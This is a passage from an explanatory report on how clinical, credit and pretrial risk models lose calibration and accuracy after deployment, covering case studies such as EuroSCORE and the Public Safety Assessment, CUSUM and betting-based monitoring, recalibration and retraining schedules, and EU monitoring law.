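The proportion of patients who have a disease often differs this much between hospitals. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other hospitals. If a model had 80% sensitivity and specificity at both, 58% of the patients it flagged at the cancer centres would have a malignant tumour, compared with 31% at the others. Every model in the study also ranked patients better at the cancer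 centres, so the base rate was not the only difference.

### What happened to models over a decade

EuroSCORE, a heart surgery risk model from 1999, is now outdated, but it is a clear example of a model becoming less accurate. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, it increasingly overestimated deaths but still ranked patients well by risk. Patients became older and were recorded as sicker, which raised their scores, while safer surgery reduced deaths. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that the hospital death rate among patients in their eighties halved over 15 years, to 4.4%, although their average EuroSCORE remained high.

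The improvement was uneven across risk factors. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the urgency of an operation still added about as much risk as before, but that a weak left ventricle or surgery on the aorta in the chest came to add less risk than a fixed model assumed. So the relation between features and outcome had changed, as well as the mix of patients.

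EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2012. According to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, its AUC in recent studies is about 0.8, the same as two years after its release. However, its predicted probabilities have needed updating again. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, another 2026 review, mentions a new EuroSCORE 3 that recalibrates them for today's patients.

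Researchers built several models of kidney injury on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals, including a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, and followed their performance until 2012. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues report that the AUCs stayed near 0.75, but that every model, whatever its algorithm, increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

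A change in the mix of patients alone would have produced the opposite results. These models all predict future events, so a new mix should have changed their AUCs and left their calibration intact. The most likely explanation is that better care lowered the risk of patients with the same recorded features. If care lowers all patients' risk by a similar proportion, their ranking by risk hardly changes. In the table above, a treatment that halved the risk in both groups would reduce the AUC only from 0.80 to 0.77, but every score would be twice as high as it should be.

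Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, tested directly whether the association between each of 48 characteristics and death in the intensive care unit changed over time. They used a registry of units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, with 25,344 admissions from September 2010 to January 2020. They divided the admissions by date into five equal groups and compared the associations across groups.

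The relationship between patient characteristics and the odds of death changed over time for 22 of the 48 characteristics. Cardiac arrest as a reason for admission multiplied the odds of death by 2.6 in the earliest group and by 4.0 in the latest. Patients with high blood pressure had lower odds of death than other patients at first and higher odds later. High blood pressure probably did not become deadly within a few years. The share of patients with the diagnosis on record rose from 38% to 61%, so the patients with and without it were no longer the same kinds of people. The number of contributing units also fell from 29 to 15. Only six of the 22 changes remained both when the researchers adjusted for the other recorded characteristics and when they adjusted for the unit.

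Despite these changes, a model built on these characteristics still ranked patients well. The researchers fitted it to the earlier groups, tested it on the next one, and repeated this four times. The AUC in the tests was between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.77 on the data used for fitting. In the final test, the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. This error is much smaller than EuroSCORE's, but the test was also easier, because the final model was fitted to admissions up to November 2016 and so was never much more than three years out of date.

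### Whether ranking declines too

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found a decline in both. The study followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. It measured calibration partly by the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high scores too high and low scores too low.

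| System | AUC before use | AUC after the first six months | Slope before use | Slope after the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the AUCs of the deterioration and sepsis models fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes dropped below 0.9. For the system that used scans, the fall in AUC was the bigger problem.

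The disagreement with the Silesian study may arise because Liberski and colleagues used a registry whose definitions never changed and which doctors filled in when the patient left the unit. Kopanitsa's systems used the data available at the time of prediction, and a growing share of it was missing, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. In the deterioration model, missing inputs had a standardised association of −0.42 with the calibration slope, compared with −0.05 for changes in patients' age and other demographics. These are only correlations, but missing inputs can damage ranking as well as calibration, as in the last row of the earlier table, and researchers using a tidy registry would not detect this damage.

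Successful treatment could also explain a fall in AUC, because it can lower a model's AUC even when the model isn't at fault. Staff acted on the alerts and lists that some of these systems produced, and Kopanitsa didn't separate this effect from the others. The safest reading is that calibration nearly always drifts, and that a stable AUC over ten years of registry data doesn't guarantee a stable AUC on a live system.

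### Decline that differs between groups

A model that is equally accurate for two groups at first may later become more accurate for one than the other, which is called fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues studied this in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), using 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. All three became less well calibrated and less accurate, with accuracy measured as the share of patients classified correctly at a fixed threshold. The readmission model declined most, as the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

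The researchers also kept a second copy of each model and recalibrated it whenever a monitoring program detected decline. They recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Recalibration dealt with the calibration problem in all three, but it restored accuracy only in the readmission model, whose sensitivity ended up lower than it had been in 2013.

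The effects on fairness were messier:

- The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but further for Black patients. Recalibration helped both groups without closing the gap that had opened.
- The gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three models. Recalibration returned it almost to its original size for readmission, limited the growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia.
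- The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and not for women, which brought the two groups closer together. Recalibration then improved it more for men, and the gap was larger again.

In the last case, the model looked fairer only because it was getting worse for men. Women had 9% of the operations, so an update fitted to all patients mostly fits men. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends at once, and they could compare only Black and White patients because other groups were too small. The individual gaps are therefore less certain than the general finding that checking for fairness once is not enough.

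### Moving a model to another place

The population can change as soon as another hospital installs a model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues discuss a model of hospital deaths from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 it predicted. In a new group of patients, the expected range was 23 to 189, so a hospital could not know in advance whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few. Its AUC in a new group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87.

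Newer models have the same problem. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, published in October 2026, concerns thyroid cancers that resist radioactive iodine. At a second location, the model's AUC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

A model can also rank patients less accurately in a new population, sometimes only because the new patients are more alike. In a study of 104 models of heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar patients. Adjusting for the difference in patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the mix of patients. Much of the rest came from flaws in the models themselves.

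Differences in equipment can affect a model's accuracy more than differences in patients. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues cite a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were similar in age, sex, weight, falls and pain, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the network's accuracy came from learning which scanners and orders went with fractures, and that would not help at a hospital with one scanner.

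### The Public Safety Assessment in Cook County

Courts have the same problem when they use a risk score developed elsewhere. Researchers built the Public Safety Assessment, the score used in the Dane County trial, on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, hoping it would work anywhere in the United States. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared those cases with court data for October 2017 to December 2018 from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

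In the original data, 55% of released people with the highest score for new crime were rearrested before trial. In Cook County, prosecutors charged 24% of such people with a new offence. Among people flagged for violence, 7% in the original data were rearrested for a violent crime, and about 1% in Cook County were charged with one. The Cook County rate for unflagged people was about 0.5%, so flagged people were still about twice as likely to be charged with a violent crime.

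Part of the difference may come from who was released. More than half of the people whom Cook County rated as high risk stayed in jail until their cases ended, and judges may have detained the most dangerous. Detention can hardly explain the whole difference, though. If judges detained 60% of the people with the highest score, about three-quarters of those detained would have had to commit a new offence if released to bring the overall rate up to 55%. The original 55% also came from released people only. Electronic monitoring and the difference between an arrest and a charge may also contribute.

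Results elsewhere vary just as much. Of the released people who had the violence warning, police in Kentucky arrested 3% for a new violent offence. In New Jersey, the figure for people in the highest risk category was 14%. A spokesman for New Jersey's courts attributed some of the difference to release rates, which were 96% in New Jersey, 84% in Cook County and 69% in Kentucky.

### Reform as a cause of shift

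Koepke and Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* that bail reform makes the data behind bail tools out of date. Legislators in all fifty states had changed their pretrial systems in the five years before the article, and many places adopted risk scores as part of the same reforms. But a score built on records from the old system can't reflect anything the new system does to reduce risk, and Koepke calls the results "zombie predictions".

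Text message reminders are the simplest example, and studies cited by The Appeal found that they reduced missed court dates by as much as 25%. With a reduction that large, a defendant whose risk was 40% would have a risk of 30%, and a judge who relies on the old figure may detain someone who would have turned up. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the score still ranks defendants correctly. But if they mostly help forgetful people, who are also likely to have missed court before, a record of missed dates will no longer indicate as much risk as it did, and the ranking will become less accurate too.

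Bail reform can also make a model's old probabilities too low. When a court stops requiring cash bail, it releases some people whom it would have kept in jail. If judges used to detain people for reasons missing from the records, those newly released may be riskier than their scores suggest, and the rate of new crime at each score could rise. Reform is therefore a good reason to distrust old probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are always too high.

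### The defenders' reply

Arnold Ventures, which funded the score, told The Appeal that the score works consistently regardless of location, and that each court can consider local factors when deciding what conditions to attach to each level of risk. Local studies support the first claim as far as ranking people by risk is concerned.

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases from two court districts in New Mexico. Of people with the lowest score for missing court, 90% attended, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share with no new offence fell from 92% at the lowest score for new crime to about 60% at the highest. The warning for violence was less accurate. In McLean County, Illinois, the Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that the rate of new crime rose by a similar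 amount with almost every step in the score. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* (2021), which covered 15,931 people in Volusia County, Florida, reached a favourable conclusion about both main scores.

The score's ability to rank defendants by risk also seems to last. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) covers 22,387 cases from New Mexico's largest county between 2017 and 2023. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, similar to those in a study of the county's cases up to March 2020. This was despite changes in failure rates and the finding that a defendant's age had almost no connection with new crime. The AUCs are modest, but they come only from people whom judges released, which can make a score look worse at ranking than it is.

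None of this answers the complaint about Cook County, because the score is a number from 1 to 6, not a probability. A local study can confirm that people who score 6 fail more often than people who score 5 without checking whether those who score 6 fail as often as judges expect. Among released people with the highest score for new crime, the failure rate was 55% in the original data, about 40% in the two New Mexico districts and 24% in Cook County. A judge who knows only the 55% figure will overestimate the risk in New Mexico and Cook County, even if the score ranks defendants equally well in all three datasets. Matthew DeMichele, who led the study in Kentucky, suggested that courts regularly recalibrate the scores to local conditions, but told The Appeal that many courts don't collect enough data to evaluate their release programmes.

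## Monitoring a model and updating it

Nobody can foresee every way a population will change, so an institution has to keep checking its model for as long as it uses it. It can compare the scores with outcomes if those arrive promptly, but otherwise it has to rely on indirect signs of trouble.

### Comparing observed and expected events

Adding up the scores of recent cases gives the number of events the model predicts. For example, a hospital could do this every month for a model that predicts death after surgery.

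| Month | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Excess | Excess minus 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 12 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Over the eight months, 101 patients died, against 85 predicted. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly the square root of the expected number, so the excess of 16 is about 1.7 standard deviations and might be due to chance. But the whole excess came in the last four months, when 59 patients died against 43 predicted. In the first four months, deaths matched the prediction exactly, at 42.

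The last column is a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each month, the hospital subtracts an allowance from the excess and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, it starts again from zero. With O for observed events, E for expected events and k for the allowance, the total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Oₜ − Eₜ − k).

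An alarm goes off when the total passes a control limit, which is 7 in this example. That happens in month 8, although no single month had more than five extra deaths. The total was last at zero in month 4, so the change probably began in month 5. The allowance is usually half the excess that the hospital wants to detect, so an allowance of 2 suits an excess of four deaths a month. This chart can only detect too many deaths, so the hospital needs a second chart that adds up E − O to catch a model that overestimates risk, as EuroSCORE came to do.

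The total number of deaths can match the prediction even when many of the scores are wrong. The hospital can look for this by fitting a line to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the score.

Here b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. Analysts usually estimate the calibration intercept a with b fixed at 1. An intercept above zero then means that the model underestimates risk on average. Kopanitsa found a slope of about 0.7 for two hospital models after six months of use. If b is 0.7 and a is 0, patients with a score of 90% have a risk of 82%, and those with a score of 10% have a risk of 18%. *Perioperative risk scores* points out that such a model may still be reliable for patients at medium risk.

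### False alarms and delay

With a lower control limit, the chart detects a decline sooner but gives more false alarms. Suppose the model predicts ten deaths every month, the allowance is 2, and the number of deaths varies only by chance (following a Poisson distribution). The table shows how the chart would perform on average.

| Control limit | Months until a false alarm, if the model is right | Months until an alarm, if deaths rise to 14 a month |
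|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 77 | 4.4 |
| 11 | about 330 | 6.3 |

Raising the limit from 7 to 11 reduces the rate of false alarms by about three quarters but delays detection by another two months. The best limit depends on how much work each alarm causes and how much harm a faulty model could do in those two months.

Small groups take longer to check because they have fewer events. Suppose a tenth of the patients belong to a minority group, in which the model expects one death a month. If deaths are 40% higher than expected, the excess reaches two standard deviations in about two and a half months among all patients, but takes 25 months in the small group. If only that group has excess deaths, the chart for all patients will probably miss them, since 0.4 extra deaths a month is far below the chart's allowance.

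Separate charts for each group would help, but they would also produce more false alarms. With 20 independent charts, each giving a false alarm every 77 months on average, the hospital would get one about every four months. It could raise all the limits to compensate, but detecting a change would then take longer in every group.

### Betting against the model

An institution that runs an ordinary significance test on each month's data will also get too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Some recent methods avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of bets. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this approach to check whether a model's error has risen above an acceptable level.

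Suppose a lender's model gives a group of borrowers a 10% risk of default. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets a ninth of their money on each loan defaulting. A winning bet makes a profit of nine times the stake, which is fair if the risk is 10%. Each default doubles the gambler's money, and each repayment costs a ninth of it. If the model is right, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long the lender keeps checking. If the true risk is 20%, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per loan and passes £20 after about 70 loans.

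This works less well if the model is accurate at first. After 100 loans with a true risk of 10%, the gambler would typically have less than 3p. If the risk then rose to 20%, the gambler would need about 80 more loans just to get back to £1.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a solution called an e-detector. A new gambler starts with £1 at every loan, and the lender adds up the money of all the gamblers. Gamblers who start after the change haven't lost any money during the good period before it. The guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will eventually happen. But if the lender sets the limit at £1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 loans.

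### Checks that don't need outcomes

A lender that predicts default within 24 months can't wait for complete outcomes before looking for problems. It can start by checking whether the inputs have changed. One common measure is the population stability index, which divides cases into categories and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If the share of applicants with irregular incomes rises from 40% to 60%, the index is 0.16. Values from 0.1 to 0.25 conventionally count as a moderate change, and higher values as a large one. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, applied the index to emergency patients at a hospital in Perth, Australia. The index for patients' main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one quarter from 2018 to 2023.

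They also trained a second model to tell patients from 2016–2017 apart from later ones. Its AUC was 0.70, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. These tests measure how different the new cases are, but not how many predictions are wrong. A large change in a feature that the original model barely uses may not make its predictions worse.

Problems with the input data can be a more useful warning than outcomes. In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, missing and late inputs were early signs of trouble, while outcomes arrived only after a delay. Staff can see immediately that a laboratory result is missing and may be able to fix the cause.

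An institution can also estimate accuracy from the risks the model predicts. The earlier model flags 320 of 1,000 patients, giving each a risk of 50%, and gives the other 680 a risk of about 6%. Its predictions are right for 160 of the flagged patients and 640 of the others, an overall accuracy of 80%. If it flags only 230 of the next 1,000 patients and its predicted risks are still correct, its predictions should be right for about 115 of the 230 and about 725 of the other 770, an accuracy of 84%.

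A different method estimates the new base rate from the share of patients that the model flags. If sensitivity and specificity are both still 80%, then

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

which gives 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%. The same 230 flags therefore lead to two very different conclusions.

| Assumption | Base rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
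|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of cases changed | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Only the base rate changed | 5% | 17% | 80% |

The data can sometimes rule out one of the assumptions. If the model had flagged only 150 patients, the second method would have given a base rate of −8%, which is impossible. But a plausible figure doesn't prove the assumption behind it.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) also aims to estimate a model's current performance without recent outcomes. In addition, it estimates how much performance would improve if engineers fixed each problem they had found. This could help a hospital decide whether to fix a missing laboratory feed before dealing with a change in how staff record symptoms.

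### Two worlds with identical inputs

No method that uses only inputs and scores can detect every decline in a model's performance. Suppose the hospital's next 1,000 patients have exactly the same recorded features as before, so the model again flags 320. The inputs and scores would be the same whether nothing had changed or a new treatment had halved the risk of the flagged patients.

| | Events, flagged | Events, unflagged | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
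|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 160 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
| New treatment | 80 | 40 | 25% | 72% |

Every input and every score is the same in both worlds, so a method that uses only these must give the same answer in both. Raising an alarm would be wrong in the first world, and not raising one would miss the decline in the second. Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence would give 80% in either world. More patients or a better algorithm wouldn't help. The hospital needs either some outcomes or an assumption that rules out one of the worlds.

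Even a few outcomes can be enough to tell the two worlds apart. Among 40 flagged patients chosen at random, about 20 would have the event in the first world and about 10 in the second. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of outcomes with predictions for all the other cases. Suppose a second model estimates that 8% of a lender's 10,000 recent decisions were wrong. In a random sample of 200 with known outcomes, it estimates 7%, but 10% were wrong. Adding the three-point difference to the 8% gives 11%. If the second model's estimates are reasonably good, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 cases alone.

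That method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late decline in accuracy. If the error rate is 10% for two years and then rises to 20%, the average takes six months to reach 12%. After four years at 10%, it takes a year.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) extends the betting approach to include cases without outcomes. Its guarantee against false alarms treats a changed base rate separately from a changed relation between features and outcome, so the user still has to assume which one applies.

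### Recalibrating or retraining

An alarm doesn't always mean the model needs an update. When the kidney model failed because of a new image format, converting the files restored most of its accuracy. If the population or its risks have changed, there are three main options.

| Update | What it estimates | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the intercept | One number | Scores that are all too high or all too low |
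| Adjust the intercept and slope | Two numbers | Scores that are also too extreme or too cautious |
| Retrain the model | Every weight in the model | Poor ranking as well |

To correct for a new base rate, each score's odds are multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. This is an intercept adjustment, because it shifts every score's log-odds by the same amount. In the earlier example, where the base rate fell from 20% to 5%, the ratio was 0.21, so a score of 50% became 17% and every score's log-odds fell by 1.56. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

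This correction is wrong if the base rate fell because the mix of cases changed. In the example with 230 flagged patients, the base rate could have fallen from 20% to 16% while every score stayed correct. The correction would then lower a correct score of 50% to 43%. If outcomes are available, it is safer to choose the intercept that makes the expected number of events equal the observed number.

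*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels. These aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, so the researchers adjusted the model's intercept. If the base rate were the only difference, a child with a 10% risk in Suzhou would have a 33% risk in Fuzhou.

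Retraining can correct more problems than recalibration, but it needs more data because it estimates more numbers. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every kind of regular updating was better than none, but refitting the model never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do equally well. Recalibration can't help, however, when the model has got worse at ranking patients by risk. If a weak heart adds less risk than it used to while an urgent operation adds just as much as before, the model needs new weights.

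Updating can also make a good model worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated populations with constant and changing event rates. When the rate was constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the original, probably because they had fitted chance variation. When the rate changed, the original model's calibration intercept drifted further from zero over time, but its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1 and it ranked patients as well as the updated models did.

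Waiting for evidence of a problem is one way to avoid unnecessary updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used this approach for hospital patients with COVID-19 in New York. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000 and updated the model only if the error passed a threshold. The models stayed well calibrated through several waves of the pandemic and always did better than their original versions.

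### How often to retrain

Two studies from 2026 compared fixed retraining schedules for models that predict on arrival whether emergency department patients will be admitted to hospital. The models are meant to forecast how many beds the hospital will need.

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. They replayed five years of the records under ten retraining schedules. For each day, they compared the sum of the children's predicted probabilities of admission with the actual number of admissions, which averaged about 38.

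| Retraining | Average error, beds per day | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.7 | 0.844 |
| Every three months | 3.7 | 0.842 |
| Every six months | 3.5 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.1 | 0.837 |
| Every three years | 5.9 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.7 | 0.822 |

Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly. That doesn't prove the two are equal, but a difference of less than 0.2 beds a day would hardly matter to a hospital. The AUC was nearly the same under most schedules, so it would have been a poor guide to when the model needed retraining. By 2024, the model that was never retrained was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, and its AUC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.80.

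The small differences between schedules may be due to chance. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, perhaps because of when the updates fell relative to the large COVID-19 wave of early 2022.

The other study covers 589,310 visits by patients of all ages to a different Perth hospital. Williams and colleagues trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the following six years. Without retraining, the average error was 7.4 beds a day. With retraining every three or six months, it was between 4.0 and 4.5, with no significant difference between the two schedules. The error on the original data was 0.035 beds. An error that small is possible only if overestimates and underestimates on different days cancel out, so the two studies' bed errors may not be comparable.

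In the all-age study, the AUC improved with retraining, but the bed error kept rising. The researchers had added each new period to all the earlier data, so recent changes had little influence. At the children's hospital, retraining used a rolling window of data, and with weekly retraining the error fell from 2.5 beds in 2019 to 1.8 in 2024. The choice of training data may therefore matter as much as the retraining schedule, though the hospitals also differed in other ways.

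These results are a weak guide for lenders. A hospital knows within hours or days whether a patient was admitted, so each retraining can use recent outcomes. A lender that retrains every month still has to wait two years for the full outcome of each loan. The hospital models also weren't meant to affect admissions, so they influenced their own outcomes less than a sepsis alert or a credit score would.

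### When missing or altered outcomes mislead a chart

A chart can raise a false alarm when people start recording more outcomes. In the biopsy example, doctors tested 80 of the 800 patients whom the model didn't flag and found four cancers. If they tested 160 the next year and found eight, the model would appear to miss twice as many cancers, even if neither the patients nor the model had changed.

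Missing outcomes can also hide a real decline in a model's accuracy. If a lender's model starts to give high-risk scores to reliable applicants with irregular incomes, the lender will refuse them and won't see whether they would have repaid. Its accepted borrowers will keep defaulting at the predicted rate, so the monitoring chart will show no problem.

Successful treatment can make an accurate model appear on a chart to overestimate risk, as with the hospital alerts. It can also hide an underestimate. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for patients whose risk without treatment has risen to 60%. If treatment halves that risk, 30% of them will have the event and the model will look perfectly calibrated. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of research on performative prediction, lists a method called CB-PDD that is meant to distinguish changes in the data caused by a model from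 changes with other causes.

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) propose a CUSUM chart that uses only untreated patients. The chart checks whether the risk at each score has changed, because untreated patients tend to have low scores and the model's overall accuracy among them would be misleading. This works if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the score and other recorded facts that the chart takes into account.

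Monitoring untreated patients can also work when doctors use information that isn't in the records, if the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a score of 40% have a 40% risk without treatment, but those left untreated have a risk of only 30% because doctors treat the patients who look most ill. If the risk among untreated patients rises to 40% and the gap is still ten points, the risk without treatment for all patients with that score has risen to 50%. If doctors also become better at spotting ill patients, the gap will widen and may hide part of the rise. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, such a change reduced the chance of detecting the model's decline by 30%.

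The chart also needs enough untreated patients at the scores where the problem occurs. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose score was above 50%. This had little effect on the timing of the alarm when risks changed for both low-scoring and high-scoring patients, but greatly delayed it when the change was concentrated among high-scoring patients. A hospital whose doctors rely heavily on a model may therefore be slow to discover that the model has become inaccurate for the patients they treat.

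Feng and colleagues also tested the chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring started in December 2019, the chart began to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came in late 2020. By May, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The test doesn't show which of these changes caused the decline in the model's performance. The researchers had also set the chance of a false alarm at 20%, which is fairly high.

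When they retrained the model after every ten patients, the chart raised no alarm. They kept the retraining data separate from the monitoring data so that the chart would not test the model on cases it had learned from. Monitoring therefore couldn't begin until October 2020, so the two charts covered different periods and can't be compared directly. In simulations, retraining delayed alarms. After a small change, it often repaired the model before the chart had enough evidence to detect a problem.

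Another option is to monitor treated and untreated patients together, giving more weight to those who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared charts of this kind for a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmission. Doctors could respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment within five days. The researchers simulated a sudden rise in risk after the 500th patient and set each chart to have a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

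A chart that ignored the effect of the appointments detected the change fastest when the risk rose for everyone, but could be among the slowest when the change affected only some patients. Among the charts that allowed for treatment, the best one checked for any group of patients whose scores were too extreme. It doesn't need weights, but it may raise an alarm about a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

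The researchers also simulated assigning appointments partly at random. The chart then detected a change in risk faster among patients who had an appointment, but more slowly among those who didn't, because fewer patients went without one. Random assignment also removes the need to assume that the records explain doctors' choices.

Ansari and colleagues point out that both of Feng's approaches can detect a change in performance without estimating its size. A hospital could use either approach to decide when to investigate, then use a causal correction or a random sample to measure the decline.

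### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from organisations that use the system, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

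Most of these duties have little practical effect yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set the main requirements for them. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, essential services and the courts. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

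Separate EU rules already require makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale, and the AI Act lets them add its requirements to their existing plans. Financial institutions have a similar option for systems such as credit scores. The amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, also allows the European Commission to relax some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, but not the requirements in Article 72.

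US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 72. Makers of medical devices, including software, must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also order studies of certain devices after they go on sale. These rules don't create a general duty to compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and some software that only supports a doctor's decision doesn't count as a device. In 2021, the FDA and Health Canada published nonbinding principles that treat monitoring as good practice. Outside medicine, the duties depend on the sector and the state.

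Since late 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a medical device. The maker can then retrain the device's model within the limits of the plan without applying again.

Article 72 doesn't specify which accuracy measures a provider should track or how to handle cases with no outcome. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template.

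## What people learn about a model from the outcomes they see

Analysts can use bounds, random samples and holdout sets to account for missing and altered outcomes, but the loan officers, doctors and judges who use a model rarely have these tools. They form their opinions of the model and of their own judgement from the cases they see turn out well or badly.

Studies had shown that predictions in clinical settings often had little validity, and sometimes none, yet people went on trusting their judgement. In 1978, the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth explained this confidence by arguing that the cases people accept can turn out well for reasons unrelated to good judgement, and that people rarely see what would have happened to the cases they reject.

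### Success without skill

Suppose four managers rate job applicants, hire those with the highest ratings and later see how many do well. In this invented example, a manager's skill is the correlation between ratings and later performance, where 0 means that the ratings are worthless and 1 means that they are perfect. (The figures assume that ratings and performance follow a joint normal distribution.)

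| Manager | Skill | Applicants who would do well | Share hired | Hires who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 0.3 | 50% | 80% | 54% |
| C | 0.3 | 50% | 5% | 74% |
| D | 0.6 | 20% | 20% | about 50% |

Manager A has the best record but no skill, since 80% of A's applicants were good and hiring at random would have done just as well. Manager D is the most skilled, but only 20% of D's applicants were good, so D has the worst record. Managers B and C are equally skilled, but C hired only the few applicants with the highest ratings.

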